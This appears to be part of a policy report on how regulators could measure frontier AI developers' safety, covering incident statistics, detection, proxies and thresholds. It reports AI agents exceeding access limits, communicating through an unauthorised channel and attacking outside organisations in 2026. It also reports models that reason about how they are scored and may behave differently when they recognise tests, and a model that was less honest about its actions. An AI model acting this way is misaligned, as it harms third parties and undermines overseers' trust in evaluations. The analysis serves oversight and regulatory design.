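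Having employees watch would protect secrets but make it much harder for staff to speak frankly. The bar on working at two laboratories is more reasonable for individuals, but applying it to the whole organisation would defeat the purpose of a common examiner. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and keeps the two apart internally. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's team at Anthropic is walled off from other METR staff, and that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that it restricts even within the organisation.

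These walls also make comparison harder. If nobody at METR can see both companies' details, nobody will notice a hidden flaw that they share. A regulator could reduce the problem by putting a separate team in each developer, with all the teams reporting in the same format to a small central group. That group would see test scores, incidents and repair times, but not source code or training methods. If two reports described similar faults, the regulator could allow one or two people to look at both companies' systems. It would also need to keep the comparison confidential, to avoid the racing effect that Armstrong and his co-authors found.

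A shared examiner would also attract thieves. In March, attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run up a bill on publicly available models. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

Suppose each examiner has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If five examiners each cover one developer, the chance that at least one developer loses its secrets in a given year is almost 10%. If one examiner covers all five, the chance is 2%, but a breach would expose all five at once. The expected number of developers exposed is 0.1 a year in both cases. The common examiner could afford better defences, but it would also be a more valuable target, including for foreign intelligence services. Some of the most sensitive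 material should therefore stay on the developers' own machines, where examiners can inspect it without taking a copy.

Staff who leave could also leak secrets. The protocols OpenAI published in November include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Long cooling-off periods would protect secrets and discourage examiners from pleasing a future employer. But few people can do this work, and fewer will take the job if it keeps them out of the industry for a year or two afterwards. A public regulator would probably have to pay them for that time.

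## Why safety outcomes are hard to observe

A safety outcome is whether harm happens, as distinct from the precautions a developer takes against it. For example, if a developer seals a test environment as a precaution, the outcome is whether the model gets out and breaks into a stranger's computers. A regulator would prefer to judge developers by outcomes, because its purpose is to prevent harm and a developer can't improve outcomes just by writing a longer safety plan.

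Safety outcomes depend on luck as well as care, so a careless developer can go years without an accident while a careful one has two in a month. Luck would average out over enough accidents, but frontier AI has only a few developers and a short history, and the regulator never learns about some of what goes wrong.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

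- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a model that passes 300 tests without a failure probably has a failure rate below 3/300, or 1%, on tests of that kind. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty.

Suppose five developers go three years without a catastrophe, which gives 15 developer-years of evidence. By the statistical rule of three, we can then exclude, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/15, or 0.2 catastrophes per developer per year. That is one a year among the five. To exclude rates above one in a thousand developer-years, the same five developers would need 600 years without a catastrophe.

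Even 15 developer-years may overstate the evidence. If the most likely catastrophe would come from a weakness that all five developers share, they do not count as five separate trials. In the extreme case, the record amounts to three one-year trials, and the limit rises to about one catastrophe per developer per year.

The clean record doesn't show that the risk is high, either, since we would see the same record if a catastrophe were impossible. It is consistent with both the view that the danger is negligible and the view that a disaster is likely within ten years.

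Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, turn the same reasoning into a forecast. For an observer with no other evidence, a system that has run without failure for a time *t* has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of running without failure for a further time *s*. Three years without failure would give a 50% chance of three more, and a 10% chance of another 27. An observer needs very strong additional evidence to reasonably be more confident than this. Someone who concludes from 1,000 hours of failure-free testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours must have more or less believed it before the testing began.

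### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. An often-quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that barely met this requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

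Proving that a system meets such a requirement is a separate problem from meeting it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours before failing. If ten copies were tested day and night, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years.

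Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this, because the common faults appear first and each later repair removes a rarer one. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control program, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

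Unlike NASA, AI developers can run enormous numbers of copies, and a million copies would cut the wait for that first failure to a little over a year. But a million tests without a failure still rule out only failure rates above three in a million. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day could fail 300 times a day.

Making testing easier also shifts doubt from the amount of testing to the way it is done. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument after computers had become much faster. Very extensive testing had become feasible, but confidence in the results was now limited by how far engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of deciding which answers were correct.

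*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known version of this calculation. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The report found that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. The figure follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

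Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the miles needed, so small improvements are almost impossible to prove.

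*Driving to Safety* assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, fairly objects that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in the car before it drives at all. It is more realistic to ask how much confidence the driving adds, but the answer is still discouraging, because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much there was beforehand.

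Engineers can be confident in a bridge or an engine part before it is used if they have designed it with a safety margin, so that it can withstand more stress than it will ever meet. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this doesn't work for software, which tends to fail on particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. The same seems likely of AI models, whose designers understand them less well than programmers understand ordinary code.

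Some researchers are less pessimistic about software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit. How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and what is already known about similar systems. For a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, both the evidence and that knowledge are scarce.

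### Telling two developers apart

A common regulator might ask only which developer is safer, rather than try to measure how safe each one is. Suppose developer A averages two serious incidents a year and developer B averages four. B is twice as dangerous, but because incidents occur irregularly, there is a 27% chance that A will have at least as many as B in any given year.

The regulator would have to wait for enough incidents to tell whether the two companies were equally safe. If they were, each incident would be equally likely to happen at either company. With true rates of two at A and four at B, each incident would have a two-thirds chance of happening at B. The length of the wait depends on how many incidents it takes to distinguish those two cases.

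Statisticians usually ask for 5% significance, meaning that the regulator would wrongly declare a difference between equally safe developers one time in twenty. They also ask for 80% power, meaning that it would spot this real difference four times in five. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of incidents needed is approximately

*N* = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) ÷ (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 68.

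At a combined six incidents a year, that takes more than eleven years. A regulator willing to make a false accusation one time in five would still need about 39 incidents, which would take six and a half years, far longer than any frontier model stays in use.

Larger differences show up much sooner. If A had one incident a year and B had ten, nine incidents would be enough to tell them apart, and the regulator would see that many within a year. Counting outcomes can therefore identify a developer that is far worse than its rivals, but it is nearly useless for ranking developers of roughly similar quality.

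Chance can make a developer look unsafe when it has done nothing wrong. Suppose five developers are equally safe and each has an average of two incidents a year. In almost one year in four, at least one of them will have five or more. A regulator that investigated the developer with the worst record each year would often pick one that was only unlucky. That is harmless if the regulator only asks questions, but not if it suspends a licence.

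The regulator must also decide what to divide the incidents by. If A's two incidents came from 5 million hours of agent work and B's four came from 40 million, A had 0.4 incidents per million hours and B had 0.1, so B was safer for the amount of work done. Road safety can be measured per mile driven, but AI has no obvious equivalent, because an hour spent summarising documents carries much less risk than an hour spent probing computer networks.

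### Incidents that nobody finds

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows about every incident. Suppose instead that developer A has 10 incidents in a year and finds 8 of them, while developer B has 20 and finds 4, and both report everything they find. A would appear twice as dangerous as B, despite having half as many incidents, because it searches for them more thoroughly.

The same figures could describe one developer in successive years. If it halved its incidents from 20 to 10 and raised the share it detected from 20% to 80%, its reported total would double from 4 to 8. If a regulator fined it for each reported incident, its fines would double even though it had improved on both measures, and it could halve them by detecting half as many incidents.

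Incidents can go unrecognised for a long time even inside well-funded companies, as the events of 2026 show. The dates for OpenAI come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). The 16 July date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed |
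|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they should not have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity; on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
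| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it; OpenAI asked whether it was affected too |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack |

It took about eight weeks after the first sighting to discover what it meant. Several people had seen part of the problem, but those in charge of the response did not know what the team in May had seen. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

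A regulator that counted incidents on 1 July would have counted none, though staff had already seen two sets of warning signs. OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders know about May and June mainly from OpenAI itself.

Anthropic found its cases by going back through old transcripts. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The earliest intrusions dated from April, and two of the three affected organisations had not noticed them, according to the news site The State of AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records that the search later turned up a fourth case. House Democrats have requested a duty to report incidents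 within 48 hours of detecting them, but under that rule the April intrusions would still have gone unreported until late July.

The search was also large. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An examiner who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of coming across any of the six. For a 95% chance, the examiner would have had to read about 55,000 runs, and would still have had to recognise the problem. Such spot checks work well for common faults, such as late reviews of alarms, but not for rare ones.

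The number of published incidents also depends on disclosure rules. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed another four, including two that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Ten extra incidents in two months would look like a sharp decline in safety to anyone who didn't know that the company had changed its reporting.

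Even a fully disclosed event can be counted in different ways. Anthropic counted the intrusions it announced in July as three incidents, but the transcripts show six runs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers all three organisations together. A regulator comparing developers would need to apply the same definition of an incident to all of them, because otherwise a company could lower its count by grouping incidents.

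A regulator can partly correct for missed incidents by having an outside examiner search the same records. Suppose developer A reports 8 incidents and developer B reports 4. The examiner finds 5 incidents at A, 4 of which A had already found. This suggests that A finds about four fifths of its incidents, so the true total would be about 10. At B the examiner finds 10, only 2 of which B had found. B seems to find about one fifth of its incidents, so its true total would be about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by counting how many of the animals they catch already carry a mark from an earlier catch.

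This method assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently. If some incidents are hard for anyone to spot, both searches will miss them and the estimate will be too low. OpenAI's later work suggests that such incidents exist. After July, it used what it had learned from the attack to improve its monitoring software, then searched old training records again. It found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. Two teams using the older software would probably have agreed with each other and missed much of this communication.

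### Each new model weakens the old evidence

Aircraft makers can combine safety data from decades of flying because this year's aircraft is much like last year's. A frontier developer replaces its product several times a year. If a model is a developer's leading model for two months without a serious incident, the rule of three excludes only rates above 3 ÷ (1/6), or 18 serious incidents a year.

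The developer should get some credit for its earlier models. Suppose each model's record counts half as much as its successor's. If the developer releases a new model every two months, its relevant experience is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … months, which never exceeds four. However long it goes without an incident, its record can't rule out incident rates below about nine a year. This bound is far weaker than the one we would get by adding up the years without discounting.

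The figure of one half is only an illustration, and nobody knows the right figure. Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software were, and so no principled way to decide how much of an old record to carry over. For conventional engineering, they suggest changing as little as possible between versions. Competition pushes frontier developers to make larger changes, since customers pay for models that can do things the last one couldn't.

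A company could instead ask the regulator to trust its methods because they have worked every time so far. If an observer starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed *n* times without a failure, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe models this is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the sixth will not be safe. The calculation assumes that the sixth model is no harder to make safe than the first five.

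A developer's past safety record may not predict its future safety when capabilities are growing. A model that can't break into other companies' computers will never do so, whatever its developer's standards, so its clean record is no evidence of how a successor that can will behave. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly similarly found that stopping the July incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

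### Models can recognise tests

If real incidents are too rare and too well hidden, a regulator might try to produce them by testing models under controlled conditions. The rule of three then applies only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for ordinary software, where it meant choosing test inputs that resembled real ones. AI models add a further problem because they can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently as a result.

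Suppose a model passes 300 tests but recognises 270 of them as tests. If it would behave well whenever it recognises a test, only the other 30 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/30, or 10%, instead of 1%. The examiner usually can't tell which 30 to count. Running more tests of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't solve this problem. If the model recognises every test, even a million passes provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

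OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident reasoned at length about how the evaluation would score them. They were wrong about the scoring, so their extra efforts gained them nothing. This is evidence that models reason about the tests they are taking, but it doesn't show that they can reliably tell a test from real work.

Anthropic's cases involved the opposite mistake. According to the statement Willison quotes, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, this was untrue, and Claude treated real organisations as part of the exercise. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that each of the three Claude models behaved differently once evidence emerged that the targets were real. An examiner therefore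 needs some idea of how the model interpreted its situation in order to interpret a result.

Records of real use avoid much of this difficulty, because the model has no test to recognise. But dangerous situations are again rare and hard to detect, because nobody has arranged them in advance or marked where they occur.

### Harm that appears late or through someone else

Some harm takes time to appear. Suppose a developer causes four incidents, spread evenly over its first year, and each takes six months to discover. At the end of the year, the regulator will know about two. The newest developers and models will therefore look safer than they are, and they are the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

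Stolen passwords or a flaw planted in widely used software could do damage long after the model responsible has been retired. If the regulator waits until most of the harm has surfaced, its judgement will be accurate but about a model that nobody uses any more. The people who built it may have moved to another company.

When harm does appear, its source may be unclear. Hugging Face could tell on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but OpenAI took four more days to realise that the agents were its own. That was a favourable case, because the developer had its own logs and was already investigating. If the same thing happened through a customer's account, or through a copy of an open model on a private computer, investigators might never find the source.

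Several parties can also share responsibility for an incident. In Anthropic's cases the model carried out the intrusion, while the developer and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about internet access. Claude also used basic techniques, according to Willison's quotation, so better security at the organisations might have kept it out. A regulator could reasonably hold Anthropic responsible for the whole event, since it ran the model. But attributing the incident to every company that contributed would count the same harm more than once, and attributing it only to the company with the most direct role would give developers a reason to assign that role to contractors.

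Safety outcomes are even harder to attribute to a developer when people act on what a model tells them. Suppose someone plans an attack with advice from one company's chatbot, writes the software with another's and tests it on a modified open model. No single developer caused the harm, and each can argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. A court might eventually apportion the blame, but any figure a regulator entered in each developer's safety record would be arbitrary.

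### How far minor incidents help

A regulator can measure safety without waiting for catastrophes, because minor incidents happen far more often. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, made this argument in reply to Kalra and Paddock's RAND study and proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He estimated that a million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. The RAND study's table gives 1.6 million miles without a crash, which its assumed fleet of 100 cars could drive in a month. Showing a 20% lower crash rate would take the fleet three years, compared with about 500 years for deaths.

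Counting minor incidents would shorten the wait for AI as well. If developers A and B had 20 and 40 minor incidents a year instead of two and four, the regulator would collect the 68 incidents it needs in about 14 months, a tenth of the time. It could also notice trends within one company, such as the rise in unauthorised communication that OpenAI found in its training records. The minor events did come before a serious one in that case, but we can't tell from one case, chosen because it ended badly, how often similar signs lead to nothing.

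Bishop argues that fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths, even when a computer is driving. Cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that stop most crashes from killing anyone, so the share of crashes that are fatal should stay roughly stable. But crashes still have to be reported accurately. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that American drivers have 382 crashes per 100 million miles, of which only 190 are reported. Minor events are easy to overlook or conceal, so a regulator that counts them gets more data but less reliable reporting.

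Nobody has established that a stable share of minor AI incidents become severe. Suppose developer A has 100 minor incidents a year, of which one in 1,000 would grow into a disaster, and developer B has 50, of which one in 100 would. B has half as many incidents but an expected 0.5 disasters a year, compared with 0.1 for A. B's share could be higher because its agents have access to more systems or are more capable once something goes wrong. The share could also rise from one model to the next at a single company, as Amodei fears when he imagines July's agents with the same faults and more ability.

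Minor incidents are therefore good evidence about minor harm, and about severe harm that has the same causes and meets the same barriers. If fewer agents ignore their access limits, the risk of another break-in like July's probably falls. But a drop in those violations is much weaker evidence about the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because that could happen without any agent breaking a rule. The regulator may have no minor incidents to count for that kind of danger.

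## What regulators can judge instead of outcomes

A regulator that can't judge developers by the harm they cause has to judge something earlier in the process. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rule by the stage of a firm's work that each one covers:

- A technology rule covers how the firm acts, for example by naming the filter that every factory must install.
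- A performance rule covers the result, such as how much of a chemical workers may breathe in, and leaves the method to the firm.
- A management rule covers planning. The firm must identify its hazards, choose its own precautions, check that they work and keep records.

Technology rules work best when firms operate in similar ways and change slowly, because one good precaution then suits them all. Performance rules need a result that officials can measure at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management rules is strongest when neither condition holds.

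Meat processing shows how a management rule works. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring processors to find the points in production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any breach. Officials do not have to approve a company's plan in advance, but they can read its records and take their own samples.

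### New Zealand's leaking buildings

A performance rule can fail badly if the result appears too late. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced many detailed instructions with a code that set out what a building had to achieve. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, but builders could choose how. Many fixed smooth cladding directly to the timber frame, leaving no gap for water to drain. From the late 1990s, they often used untreated timber.

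Inspectors would see dry walls in a new house, and the rot appeared years later. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion in total. The performance rule was one cause, along with poor inspection and fashionable designs without eaves. Officials had adopted a rule about results when they could check only the design at the time. They later tightened the technical guidance on treated timber and drainage gaps, which moved the system partway back to technology rules.

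Frontier AI has the same delay between the work and the result. The leading developers use fairly similar methods, which would suit a technology rule, but those methods change within months. The industry is therefore a natural candidate for management rules by Coglianese and Lazer's criteria, and most current laws are of that kind.

| Kind of rule | Example in AI |
|---|---|
| Technology | A requirement to store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them (OpenAI recommends this, but the main frontier laws do not rely on such rules) |
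| Performance | China's filing test, which sets minimum pass rates for a model's answers |
| Management | The EU's Code of Practice, California's law on safety frameworks and the proposed FRONTIER Act |

### Rules that make developers write their own plans

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A developer that signs this chapter must write a framework that sets out risk levels and the safeguards each level requires.

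For each model, the developer then examines four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explains the decision in a report to the AI Office. The Code, which Meta declined to sign, sets no numerical limit on risk, so the developer writes the criteria and the AI Office has to judge whether they are good enough.

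California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Both duties matter because a law can require planning without either. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but let them keep the plans secret and did not require them to carry the plans out.

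In May, OpenAI published a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both the Californian and the European requirements. It applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

A developer that writes its own plan can also choose which harms to plan for, unless the law defines them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would exceed California's threshold for deaths but not OpenAI's. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but a regulator would still need a single definition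 to compare developers' plans.

### How a proxy redirects effort

To tell a good plan from a bad one, the regulator needs proxies, observable things that stand in for the outcome. Developers will then work on the proxies. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why this can make things worse. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time on what the test does not measure.

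Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between two risks, and the regulator tests only one of them. A risk that receives *n* units of effort causes 1/(1 + *n*) incidents a year. An even split gives 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.33 incidents a year. Putting everything into the tested risk gives 1/11 + 1 = 1.09, more than three times as many, even though the test result is better.

A developer that still cares about the untested risk will not go that far. If an incident of the tested kind costs the developer *w* times as much as one of the untested kind, its best choice is to make 1 + *a* equal to √*w* × (1 + *b*).

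| Cost of a tested incident, relative to an untested one | Effort on the tested risk | Effort on the untested risk | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 4 times | 7 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 25 times | 9 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Only tested incidents cost it anything | 10 | 0 | 1.09 |

Most of the harm here comes from extreme pressure, not moderate pressure. Without any regulation, the developer might spend four units of effort, two on each risk, for a total of 0.67 incidents. A regulator that made it spend ten and judged it entirely on the test would more than double its effort but still increase the number of incidents. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, weak incentives for the measurable ones may be better than strong ones. Weak incentives work only if the developer would put some effort into both tasks without being pushed.

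The example assumes that effort on one risk does nothing for the other. In practice, a more secure test environment protects against several dangers at once, so rewarding it would divert less effort. If the regulator could test either risk but not both, it could also choose one at random after the developer had done the work. The developer would then do best to split its effort evenly. Random choice does not help with a risk that nobody knows how to test.

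### Dangerous-capability thresholds

The most common proxy in developers' own policies is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI has been rewriting this framework since August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

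A model can't do harm that is beyond its abilities, so its capabilities do bear on how dangerous it is. But a capability threshold shows only when a developer needs safeguards, not whether they work, and it leaves out how a model tends to behave. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was reportedly less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A regulator that looked only at capabilities could have missed both faults.

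On 30 November OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether they could reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the correct next pieces of text probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

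perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

A model that gives two correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it picked at random from four options each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

Unlike a hacking test, perplexity can track general progress before anyone knows which dangerous skills a model will acquire. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

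A developer could exploit these weaknesses by measuring perplexity on unusually difficult text, which would make its model look weaker. It could also stop training just short of the threshold and then give the model more time to reason. A regulator could prevent the first by choosing the text itself and keeping it secret. It would have to keep comparing perplexity with other tests to detect the second. If two models had the same perplexity but one completed twice as many hacking tasks, perplexity would no longer be a good guide to the danger of hacking.

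### What Volkswagen's cars did on the road

Thresholds depend on tests, and a predictable test is easy to cheat. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back afterwards. On the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

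Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW in the same study mostly stayed within it. The road measurements showed that the laboratory test no longer predicted real emissions. The BMW's results made it hard to argue that no diesel car could meet the limit on the road.

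Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Rost argues that disclosure is then no longer enough, because even full access to a model's weights and training records does not determine how it will behave. Disclosure alone is probably inadequate, but a regulator could still do what the West Virginia researchers did and compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use. If a model exceeded its access limits in 1% of tests but 5% of a comparable sample of real tasks, the regulator would need to give the test results much less weight.

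### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because a safeguard worked or because of luck. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and is stopped, the containment worked but the model's training did not. If it gets out and happens to find nothing to attack, the containment failed too. A regulator that counted both kinds of near miss together would lose the most useful information, which is what failed in each case.

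Near misses often have the same causes as accidents. American nuclear regulators count similar events, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, to decide how closely to inspect a plant. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. A definition that included only successful breaches would exclude most of the early evidence.

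A developer can most easily report fewer near misses by looking for fewer. Aviation reduces this temptation by separating reporting from punishment. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Confidentiality is harder to provide for five AI developers than for thousands of pilots, because an official who read about an unusual incident could probably guess which developer it came from. A regulator could still protect developers who report incidents from fines.

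An examiner could check whether a developer is still looking for breaches by planting harmless imitations in its records. Suppose the developer finds 12 of 16 planted breaches in one year and 6 of 16 in the next, while its reports of real near misses fall from 30 to 15. Dividing the reports by the detection rates, 75% and 37.5%, gives an estimated 40 near misses in both years, so the apparent improvement came entirely from worse detection. This method would work only if the planted breaches closely resembled real ones.

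An accident with no near misses before it might have developed in a way nobody was monitoring. If investigators found that it had, a falling count of near misses elsewhere would not show that similar accidents were becoming less likely.

### Quality of management

Coglianese and Lazer argue that clear planning and procedures matter most when accidents come from breakdowns in complex systems, or when many people and machines must work together. The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in fit that description, because the leaders of OpenAI's response did not know what another team had already seen. A regulator could look at how quickly staff deal with alarms, whether bad news reaches senior managers, and how often a safety objection delays a launch.

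These measures are also easy to distort, because staff can clear every alarm on time by dismissing it without investigation. A formal certificate is even less direct evidence of safety. OpenAI's framework draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can meet a standard like this by having procedures for finding and reducing risks, even if its engineers do both badly.

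Hospitals provide a large body of evidence on whether certified organisations get better results. In 2018 the medical journal *BMJ* published a comparison of 4,400 American hospitals, covering more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over. Independent organisations had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state inspectors had reviewed the other 1,063.

| Result | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
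|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Patients' overall rating, in stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet the researchers' own standard for statistical significance. The difference in readmissions did, but it was modest. Since the other hospitals had also been inspected, the comparison suggests that private accreditation achieved little more than state review, not that inspection is useless.

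Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. This is reasonable because a programme to prevent infections might work well without changing the overall death rate much. But if supporters can choose the outcomes after seeing the results, they will nearly always find one that improved.

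*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of earlier research, is more favourable. Of 24 studies of clinical outcomes, 15 found benefits, 5 found none and no study found overall harm. Some of the positive studies found lower mortality in hospitals that met more of the standards than in those that met fewer. This suggests that a detailed compliance score contains more information than a certificate that three quarters of hospitals hold. It does not prove that the standards saved lives, because better-funded hospitals may be better at both meeting standards and keeping patients alive.

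The choice of accreditor seems to matter less. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by two organisations on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in only one, deaths from heart failure. At the usual 5% level, 24 comparisons would produce about one such difference by chance alone.

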